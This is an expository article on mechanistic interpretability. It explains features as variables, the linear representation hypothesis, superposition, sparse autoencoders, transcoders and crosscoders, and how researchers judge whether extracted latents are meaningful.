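# Interpretable features as the variables of a language model's computation, and the evidence that they are meaningful

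## What it means for a feature to be a variable in a model's computation

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues by doing arithmetic on long lists of unlabeled numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out from those numbers what procedure the network has learned. Much of its recent work is based on the idea that researchers can rewrite the lists in terms of *features*, which act in the network's computation as variables do in a computer program. Each feature stands for something definite, such as that the text is in French, that a word is a surname, or that a bracket is still open. The usual mathematical form of this idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found five papers that used the name up to the end of 2022 and 612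 by December 2025.

The models discussed here are transformers, and this description of them follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting state of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position. Every layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the earlier layers' outputs. After the last layer, a final multiplication turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

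The model alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token position to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. They multiply the stream by a table of weights to get a longer list of numbers, apply a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiply by another table to return to the stream's original length. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A *neuron* is one entry in the longer list. An *activation* is the list of numbers the model holds at one layer for one token, or the value of a single neuron there. Activations vary with the text, while the weights, also called parameters, stay fixed once training ends.

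Many neurons share the residual stream's dimensions (entries). A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model contain about 100 times as many. All of these neurons pass their results to later layers through the same vector. What one layer adds stays there until another layer removes it, which is why Elhage and colleagues compare the dimensions to memory.

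### Parameters as a program, activations as its memory

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes memory in a larger analogy. He asks the reader to imagine someone who has only a program's compiled binary and wants to know how the program works.

| Ordinary program | Neural network |
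|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Parameters |
| Processor or interpreter that runs it | Architecture |
| Memory (the program's state) | Activations |
| Variable, or memory location | Neuron, or direction in activation space |

The last row matters most. The arithmetic in y = x + 5 is clear, but we can't tell what the statement means without knowing what x and y stand for. If x is the hour in London in winter and y is the hour in Karachi, it converts between time zones. If x is the price of an order and y is the total, it might add a delivery charge. Similarly, a parameter in a network sets how strongly one activation raises or lowers a later one. We can't interpret that connection without knowing what the two activations represent, so reading every parameter of a model would not be enough to understand its program.

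Olah points out that a variable's meaning ultimately comes from how operations elsewhere in the program use it. A label on a variable is therefore partly a claim about how it is used. A record of the variable's past values can suggest a label but isn't enough to confirm it.

Besides lacking variable names, a reverse engineer has to decide which parts of a block of memory form one variable before asking what that variable stands for. In ordinary programs, a byte usually holds one thing because processors operate on whole bytes. MLP neurons offer a weaker version of this guide. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training somewhat more likely to align meanings with individual neurons, and such a layer is said to have a *privileged basis*. The residual stream has no privileged basis. One could rotate the whole stream, rotate every weight table that touches it to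 match, and get a model that behaves identically even though every individual entry has changed. Individual entries are therefore poor candidates for variables. A *direction*, meaning a fixed vector along which one can measure the activation, is a better candidate because it can point anywhere.

Olah's reason for looking for variables, rather than studying what the model does, is the curse of dimensionality. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the length of the input, so nobody can understand the network by surveying them. Programmers avoid the same problem because code is a finite description of behaviour on endlessly many inputs. They can read the code because memory divides into variables that they can think about one at a time. Olah considers this division into variables more important than the division of a program into modules, since a program written as one giant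 function would be hard to understand, but one whose memory had no coherent variables would be "terrifying".

Someone who reverse engineers a compiled program is recovering variables that a programmer chose, but a trained network has no source code, and nothing guarantees that its activations divide neatly into variables. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that single neurons and attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer) each respond to several kinds of thing, and that some representations may spread across several layers. If the variables exist, researchers have to find them somewhere other than in individual neurons, heads or layers.

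### Features as directions

Researchers have not agreed on what a feature is. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. It could be any property that a person understands, but that excludes, for example, a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model had discovered and chemists had not. The paper settles on a third definition, which it concedes is slightly circular: a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron.

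They are more precise about how a network holds its features. The *linear representation hypothesis* says that an activation is a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each feature:

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is the feature's value on the current token, which is zero for most features most of the time. In the analogy, $w_i$ is the variable's address and $f_i$ is its current content. The hypothesis requires only that the activation depend linearly on the feature values. The features themselves can depend on the text in arbitrarily complicated ways, as whether a sentence is sarcastic may depend on its words.

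The main argument for expecting features to be directions comes from the architecture. A neuron first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so if a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can detect it in one step. A more exotic format would take several layers to decode. Older results on word vectors also support the idea, though they are less solid than their fame suggests. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", but Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on the usual analogy test and below 30% on a larger one.

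The strong form of the hypothesis says that all the features a network uses are directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a claim of this kind "almost certainly false" for transformers, but says that directions approximate some human-readable features well. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists counterexamples. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels and colleagues, 2024) finds that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Three other models represent the numbers in two-digit sums on a spiral.

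A day-of-the-week feature that forms a circle takes two numbers to write down, but it is still a variable. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah acknowledged that the 2022 formulation had conflated the claim that each feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features behave linearly, meaning that they add to one another and grow in proportion to their intensity. He regards linearity as the part that matters. Circles still cause a practical problem, because a method that looks for single directions will report a circle as several separate features, and a person reading the output may never learn that they belong together.

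The weak form of the hypothesis is only that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues object that hardly any finding could refute it, since each success or failure concerns one feature in one model. They argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only when it specifies the model, the layer, the dataset and the exact feature. They give the example of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes (simple linear classifiers fitted to activations) predicted whether a square held a black or a white stone with 62 to 75% accuracy. When researchers trained probes to predict instead whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. The activations did encode the board, but with a different variable from the stone color that a person would have chosen first.

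### More features than dimensions

The formula puts no limit on $d$, the number of features. A space of $m$ dimensions can hold at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another, so if $d$ is larger than $m$, some directions must overlap. In *superposition*, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. This is possible because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $m$. However, measuring along one direction also picks up a little of every active feature whose direction overlaps with it, which is called interference.

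A case small enough to do by hand has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1=(1,\,0),\qquad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

A ReLU neuron in the next layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction (multiplying entry by entry and adding up), then replacing a negative result with zero. Feature values are zero or positive, and each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others.

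| True values | Activation | Dot products | After cutting off negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, all the interference is negative, so the cut-off removes it and the reading is exact. With two features active at 1, each reduces the other's reading to half its true value. Doubling every reading would correct this row but make the row above it wrong. If one of the two features is much weaker, its reading drops to zero. A better decoder could still recover both values in these two-feature cases, because only one set of values fits each activation as long as no more than two features are ever active. In the last row, three equally active features cancel to the zero vector, which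 is also the activation when no feature is active. No decoder can distinguish these two cases, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out for the same arrangement in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

So the scheme works when features are *sparse* (rarely active). Suppose each of the three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Then two or more are active together on about 1% of the inputs where any is active. If each is active on half of all inputs, that figure rises to 57%.

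Small networks can learn to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five synthetic features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a companion experiment with 20 features and about five dimensions, a version without the ReLU kept only as many features as it had dimensions. These experiments show that superposition can occur and that sparsity favours it. But the experimenters built the features into the data, and they say it is very unclear what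 carries over to real networks.

Storing a feature along a direction and being able to read it off linearly are separate conditions, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) builds its theory on this distinction. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two features share a single dimension, one pushing the value up and the other pushing it down. As the features get rarer, a readout with a ReLU approaches perfect recovery of both, but the best linear readout accounts for only half of each feature's variance, however rare they are. Poor performance by a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the feature.

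Superposition and *polysemanticity* are different, although people often use the terms interchangeably. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has neurons, forces some neurons to be polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition. For example, a layer with two neurons could hold two features along the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each feature changes both neurons, so both neurons look polysemantic. But the features don't interfere, because their directions are at right angles, and a 45-degree rotation gives each feature its own coordinate.

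This difference affects how hard it is to find the variables. If the features were only rotated relative to the neurons, a model would have at most as many features as dimensions, and a suitable change of coordinates would separate them all. Under superposition no rotation can do that, so finding the features requires exploiting sparsity, as sparse autoencoders do (small networks that rebuild a model's activations from a few active units at a time). According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained language model comes from superposition rather than other causes, and the standard explanation was openly disputed in 2026.

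### What "meaningful" can mean

A researcher who calls a feature meaningful may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that a person can describe the unit, for example as active on legal language and little else. This claim concerns only how well a description matches a pattern of activity, not where the pattern comes from. A unit can be a variable without being describable in this way, because a network may compute with quantities that nobody recognises. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (adding numbers on a clock face) using a Fourier transform, which its investigators understood only afterwards.

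A stronger claim is that a feature belongs to the model, and not to the text or the method that extracted it. Text has structure of its own, and a method designed to return a list of directions will return one for any input. Reconstructing the activations accurately isn't enough to support the claim, because different sets of directions can do so equally well. For example, any weighted sum of a "cat" direction and a "car" direction is also a weighted sum of "cat plus car" and "cat minus car". Showing that the model's variables are cat and car takes some further fact, such as that this pair gives a sparser description, recurs in other models, or is the one later layers respond to.

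The strongest claim is that the model computes with the unit. Programs sometimes write a value to memory that no later instruction reads. Someone inspecting the memory could correctly identify that value and see that the program wrote it, but the value would not explain the output. Similarly, a layer of a network may add information to the residual stream that no later layer uses. To support the claim, a researcher has to change the unit and trace the effects downstream. Those effects must occur through the route the explanation gives, because a large enough change to the activations in almost any direction will have some effect.

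Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a finer scale with six levels. The lowest is that some decoder does better with the activation than without it, and the highest is that an account in terms of features predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. The scale has no level for whether a feature can be described in words. That seems right for a scale of evidence about mechanism, though most studies begin with description and the most striking examples come from it. Each of the three claims needs its own test, and the experiments in the following sections test all three. Any such test requires a list of candidate features. Researchers can read the directions off the weights in the toy models, but in a trained language model they have to estimate the directions, their number and the values they take from the activations alone.

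## How candidate features are extracted from activations

The easiest way to find a direction in a trained model is to decide beforehand what it should represent. To find a direction for French, a researcher collects activations from French and other text and fits a linear probe, which predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The weights give the direction. A cruder method, which requires no fitting, is to subtract the average activation over all text from the average activation on French text. Shi and colleagues describe a study that used such averages to build a *dictionary*, a set of directions from which activations can be rebuilt. The study covered sentences like "After Ana and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", for which earlier work had established what information GPT-2 small tracks. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with ones rebuilt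 from the dictionary, the model could still complete such sentences correctly.

A probe finds only concepts that somebody thought to look for, and its success shows only that the activations contain the information. Shi and colleagues point out that linear probes can recover many properties of the input even from networks with random weights. A language model presumably has many variables, some of them unfamiliar, so a method for listing them has to work without labels.

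### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

The usual method for extracting candidate features from activations is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its units are called *latents*, a name that leaves open whether they match the model's features. Two 2023 papers established the method for language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues) applied it to the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues) applied it mainly to the residual streams of two small Pythia models.

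1. Collect. The researcher runs the language model on a large body of text and saves the activation at one chosen place for every token. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations. The language model itself doesn't change from here on.
2. Encode. The SAE multiplies each activation by a table of weights with one row per latent and adds a constant to each result. This gives one number per latent.
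3. Keep few. A ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero. After training, nearly all latents are at zero on any given token.
4. Decode. The SAE multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction and adds up the results.
5. Compare. A loss function scores the rebuilt activation against the original.
6. Update. The training algorithm nudges the weights of the SAE to lower the loss, then repeats with the next batch.

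With $h$ for the activation, as before, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = z_1\hat w_1 + z_2\hat w_2 + \dots + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$, and $\hat w_i$ is its direction, a column of the decoder's weight table. If all goes well, each $\hat w_i$ estimates the direction of some feature and $z_i$ estimates that feature's value. The loss for one activation is

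$$L = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\,(z_1 + z_2 + \dots)$$

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The other term favors latent values that are small and mostly zero, and $\lambda$ (lambda) sets its weight.

When two dictionaries are equally accurate, the penalty determines which has the lower loss. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, a dictionary of the true directions and a dictionary of four latents pointing right, left, up and down can both rebuild every activation exactly. When only feature 2 is active, at value 1, the activation is (−0.5, 0.87). The true dictionary needs one latent at 1, while the other needs 0.5 of "left" and 0.87 of "up", for a total of 1.37, so the penalty favours the true directions. But when features 1 and 2 are both at 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the total is 2 for the true dictionary and 1.37 for the other.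 The penalty favours the true directions overall only because features are rarely active together, which is the same sparsity that makes superposition workable.

Training can also halve the penalty without changing the rebuilt activation, by halving every latent value and doubling the length of every direction. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1.

Bricken and colleagues deliberately avoided more powerful algorithms for this problem because an iterative solver might recover values that the language model itself cannot extract. An SAE's encoder closely resembles an MLP layer, so the model can plausibly extract whatever the encoder can. This resemblance gives some reason to think that a latent belongs to the model rather than to the method, but it does not test whether it does.

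### Shrinkage and the rules that replaced the penalty

What researchers want to limit is the number of active latents, whose average per token is called L0. The sum of latent values is a convenient substitute because it changes smoothly during training, but it charges for size as well as number. Suppose one latent points exactly along a feature whose true value is 2, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The loss is then

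$$(2-z)^2 + 0.1z$$

The loss $(2-z)^2 + 0.1z$ has slope $-2(2-z)+0.1$, which is zero at $z = 1.95$. The loss there is 0.0025 + 0.195 = 0.1975, compared with 0.2 at the correct answer of 2. Training therefore produces an answer that is slightly too small, an effect known as shrinkage.

The amount subtracted is $\lambda/2$ whatever the true value is, so weak features lose the largest fraction of their value. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a true value of 0.2 becomes 0.15, a loss of a quarter, and anything up to 0.05 becomes zero. The post *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* derives this general form. A larger $\lambda$ makes the latents sparser but increases the bias.

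The ReLU causes a related problem. Interference can leave a small positive reading, say 0.3, when a feature is absent. Subtracting 0.3 from every reading removes it, but also turns a genuine 2 into 1.7. The remedy is to determine which latents are on separately from how large they are. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) used a separate encoder path for each step and applied the penalty only to the path that switches latents on. At many places in the models they studied, this halved the number of active latents needed for a given accuracy. According to Shi and colleagues, though, most of the gain came from better directions and only a small part from removing shrinkage.

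Later designs use simpler rules.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced *JumpReLU* SAEs, in which each latent has its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of active latents, regardless of how large their values are. A small change in a threshold usually leaves this number unchanged and so provides no gradient, so the training procedure estimates one from values close to the threshold. Each threshold ends up roughly where keeping a barely active latent reduces the squared error by $\lambda$, the amount that latent adds to the penalty.

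*TopK* keeps the $k$ largest readings on each token and drops the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) adopted it at OpenAI in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, partly because it lets the user set L0 directly instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it. However, TopK forces a simple token to use as many latents as a complicated one. *BatchTopK*, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), keeps the $n \times k$ largest readings across a batch of $n$ tokens, so the number of latents can vary between tokens as long as it averages $k$.

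A made-up batch of two tokens and four latents shows how the rules differ. The readings are 2.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1 on token A, and 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 on token B. The JumpReLU thresholds are 0.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.15, and $k$ is 2.

| Rule | What stays on | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Every positive reading | 2.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 |
| JumpReLU | Readings above the latent's own threshold | 2.0, 1.2, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.2 |
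| TopK | The two largest on each token | 2.0, 1.2 | 0.6, 0.3 |
| BatchTopK | The four largest in the batch | 2.0, 1.2, 0.9 | 0.6 |

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda found that a BatchTopK dictionary for GPT-2 small or Gemma 2 2B (a small open model from Google) can activate a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. During training, the method ranks latent activations across a whole batch, so the latents kept for a token depend on the other tokens in the batch. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK rebuilt activations more accurately than JumpReLU at every sparsity tested, but it disturbed the model's predictions less only at the sparsest setting, which averaged 16 latents per token.

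*Matryoshka* SAEs, named after the nesting dolls, change the loss instead of the selection rule. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) puts the latents in a fixed order and trains the first few to rebuild the activation alone, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss is the sum of the squared errors from these reconstructions. The paper's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B use BatchTopK to decide which latents stay on. The nesting is meant to protect general concepts. In an ordinary SAE, a latent for commas can activate on commas in place of a latent for punctuation (absorption), because training favors one active latent over two. In the nested version, the smallest group must rebuild the activation without the comma latent, so it needs a general one. Nesting makes the reconstruction slightly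 less accurate. It is also the researcher's assumption, so a tidy hierarchy in the results is partly a product of the loss.

### What the user chooses and what the dictionary misses

To train an SAE, researchers choose the layer, the width (the number of latents), the sparsity and the training text. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used layer 12 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B, 73,728 latents (32 for each dimension of the residual stream), L0 values from 80 to 320, and 500 million tokens of web text. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one GPU. These choices are typical. The width does not indicate how many features the model has, and a badly chosen L0 can make latents mix features together.

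The text an SAE is trained on also matters. In the study of name sentences, SAEs trained on text from the task performed almost as well as the dictionary built from labels, while SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test. Shi and colleagues caution that the SAEs trained on general text were also tuned less.

The features an SAE finds also depend on what counts as one input. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 compares an ordinary SAE with one trained on activations averaged over a whole conversational turn, using the same chats and the same layer of the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one test conversation, the assistant wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's most active latents concern digits and arithmetic, while the averaged version has a highly active latent for wrong answers to number puzzles. In an evaluation by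 another language model, the averaged latents described a turn more completely but were worse at distinguishing it from other turns. Neither set of latents is wrong, but each on its own would give a reader a rather different idea of what the model represents.

Whatever the settings, the rebuilt activation differs from the original. The difference, $h - \hat h$, is the *reconstruction error*, and the dictionary offers no account of what is in it. Researchers usually report its size through the explained variance:

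$$1-\frac{\text{average of }\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the mean activation. Perfect rebuilding scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0.

A small reconstruction error can still make a model's predictions much worse. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they replaced the original activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older scale, where zero is the model's performance with the residual stream set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream damages performance so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well, so the 10% figure seems much more informative. Making the SAE wider may not remove all of the error. The team's curves of error against size fit substantially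 better with a constant term that remains at any size, perhaps because activations contain noise or structure that sparse directions don't capture.

Dictionaries also contain *dead latents*, which stop activating during training and so stop learning. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset such latents to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents in large dictionaries were dead when they used no countermeasures. They cut this to 7% in the GPT-4 dictionary by initializing each encoder row to point in the same direction as its decoder vector and by training dead latents to reconstruct the error the live ones left. In a dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, about 12 million ever activated.

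### Standing in for a layer's computation

An SAE describes what a model holds in memory at one point, but not the operation that put it there. A *transcoder* goes further by predicting an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give it the same encoder and decoder as a ReLU SAE and change only the target:

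$$L = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h)-\mathrm{TC}(h)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,(z_1+z_2+\dots)$$

The result is a wider version of the MLP layer in which few units are active at once. Each latent has an encoder row $u_i$, which sets what it responds to, and a decoder direction $\hat w_i$, which sets what it adds to the residual stream. Since layers communicate by adding to that stream, the direct contribution of latent $i$ to the reading of latent $j$ in a later layer is simply

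$$z_i \times (\hat w_i \cdot u_j)$$

If the dot product is 0.4 and latent $i$ has the value 3, latent $i$ adds 1.2 to the reading of latent $j$. On another text, where latent $i$ has the value 1, it adds 0.4. The dot product is the same for both texts because it depends only on the weights.

SAEs offer no such constant. An SAE latent before an MLP layer is linked to one after it through the original neurons, and the strength of the link depends on which of those neurons are above zero on a given text. Dunefsky and colleagues describe a hypothetical experiment in which a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent. From that result alone, a researcher couldn't tell whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether Polish surnames would fail to do so on some texts. With a transcoder, researchers can answer such questions for the direct path from the weights.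 They can also use the weights to guess what a latent responds to without running the model. For example, multiplying one GPT-2 small latent's encoder row by the vector of every token in the vocabulary gave the highest scores to "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

We can learn more about a model's variables from a transcoder, which stands in for a layer, than from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which reconstructs the layer's activations. This is because a transcoder makes explicit the operations that, on Olah's account, give a variable its meaning. To succeed, a transcoder must also reproduce something the model computes, whereas an SAE can do well by compressing whatever patterns the activations contain.

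But the constant connections belong to the transcoder, and they describe the model only as accurately as the transcoder imitates it. The formula also treats how attention moves information as fixed. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as accurate as SAEs on three small models, but Google DeepMind's researchers found them consistently worse at six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Shi and colleagues note that part of the disagreement could arise because researchers tune their preferred method better. In a blind comparison on a Pythia model, Dunefsky and colleagues also judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, against 38 of 50 for an SAE, too small a difference to mean much.

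Both methods treat each layer separately, so a feature that persists in the residual stream can appear in the dictionary of every layer it passes through. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) proposed the *crosscoder* in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. It uses one set of latents to read and rebuild the activations of several layers at once. On an 18-layer model it rebuilt activations better than separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, though at large scale it needed about twice the computation to reach the same loss. It is doubtful that crosscoder latents really span layers. The decoder weights of standard crosscoders spread evenly over the layers, but *fmxcoders* reports that one or two layers effectively determine when an average latent is active.

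Researchers also use crosscoders to match latents between versions of a model. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) tracks latents across snapshots of a single training run. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that when a crosscoder compares two models, the latents exclusive to one model tend to be active too often, and on too many unrelated things, to interpret. These are the latents researchers would most like to understand. A *cross-layer transcoder* combines the ideas behind crosscoders and transcoders. It reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers use it to draw attribution graphs, which trace how latents lead to an output.

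Many of these dictionaries are free to download. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Shi and colleagues estimate that it took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Its standard versions have an L0 near 100, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). For newer models, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 for four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and other groups' transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B and four sizes of Qwen 3. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that the Qwen 3 transcoders have 163,840 latents each. The number of latents is not a count of features, since many latents in Gemma Scope, for example, probably overlap, according to its release.

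### What the loss does not measure

None of these losses measures whether a latent is meaningful. An SAE's loss combines a reconstruction error with a measure of sparsity, and it would be just as low if no one could describe a single latent. It also doesn't depend on what later layers do with the activation. Bricken and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a latent's effect on the model's output isn't used in training and can therefore serve as an independent check on what the latent seems to represent.

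A low loss doesn't guarantee that a dictionary's latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with a direction for every possible activation, which would reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active latent but reveal no structure. Realistic dictionaries can fail in less obvious ways. Some whose directions stay frozen at random values score nearly as well as trained ones on several standard tests. Improving the loss hasn't reliably made latents easier to interpret, either. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues found that randomly chosen latents from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs were about equally interpretable, although the three designs differed in reconstruction accuracy.

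Squared error also gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, whether or not the model depends on them. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that devoted 593 latents to the neighbourhood of one such direction. After the first token, replacing values along that direction with values from other text barely changed the model's output. End-to-end training instead penalises changes to the model's output when the rebuilt activation replaces the original. A version that also penalised changes to later activations devoted two latents to the same neighbourhood. However, training on the output alone gave different latents from one run to the next, and the model reached its output by different internal routes. End-to-end training also weakens the independent check that Bricken and colleagues valued, and its loss still has no term for whether a person can understand the result.

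Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE is working, as measures like error on fresh data do in most of machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory. After training an SAE, researchers therefore have to test whether its latents are interpretable, starting with the text on which they are active.

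## Reading what activates a feature: descriptions and how they are scored

In their October 2023 study of a one-layer transformer, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes and looked most closely at one with 4,096 latents. They tested four of its latents in detail, ones that seemed to respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing binary data in letters and digits). The team acknowledges picking these four because a short program can recognise each kind of text. Most latents are harder to test, because nobody can write a short program that recognises, for example, text about fantasy games.

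### The Arabic script latent

To check the label "Arabic script", the team needed a way to recognise Arabic script that didn't depend on the SAE. They used a formula that compares how likely a piece of text $s$ is in Arabic script with how likely it is in the training data overall:

$$\log\frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

A high score means the text is probably in Arabic script. If the label is right, the script should be Arabic whenever the latent is active (specificity), and the latent should be active whenever the script is Arabic (sensitivity).

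The latent is quite specific to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its value is above 5. Most of the latent's total activity, summed across tokens, still falls on Arabic text. In a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its value, so weak activations on other text do less harm. Bricken and colleagues expect the same of deeper models but say they have no conclusive argument for it.

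Sensitivity is less consistent, since the latent is sometimes inactive on Arabic script. In the random examples the team looked at, it was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic counterpart of "the". Another latent specific to Arabic script was active on exactly those instances. Many Arabic characters take up two tokens, and the latent is typically active only on the second, while a different latent covers the first. So "Arabic script" describes when this latent is on better than when it is off. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's activity and the formula's output is 0.74, which reflects both kinds of error.

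Some of the disagreement in such a test can come from the formula. The DNA latent has a correlation of 0.8 with its formula, and the formula misses sequences containing spaces or punctuation that the latent activates on.

### Ratings by people

Four hand-picked latents are weak evidence about the other 4,092, so Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, rated 162 randomly selected latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The team divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and had him rate examples from each interval separately, giving 412 ratings in total. A high rating required a confident and specific explanation that fitted both the examples and the next tokens the unit made more likely.

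The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median latent interval scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The difference is large, but it rests on the judgement of one author. As with Arabic script, the explanations fitted intervals of high activation better than those of low activation. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a latent's direction may be at a slight angle to the feature it should match, which would make its weak activations inconsistent.

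Cunningham and colleagues made a similar comparison in the same year, using GPT-4 instead of a person. They compared SAE latents in the residual stream with the stream's individual entries, random directions, and directions from two older statistical methods. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most, and independent component analysis looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible. With 150 units from each method, the SAE latents scored far higher in the early layers. By layer 4 they were about level with independent component analysis, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage over any of the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that later latents may be harder to describe from the text that activates them, but they can't tell which explanation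 is right.

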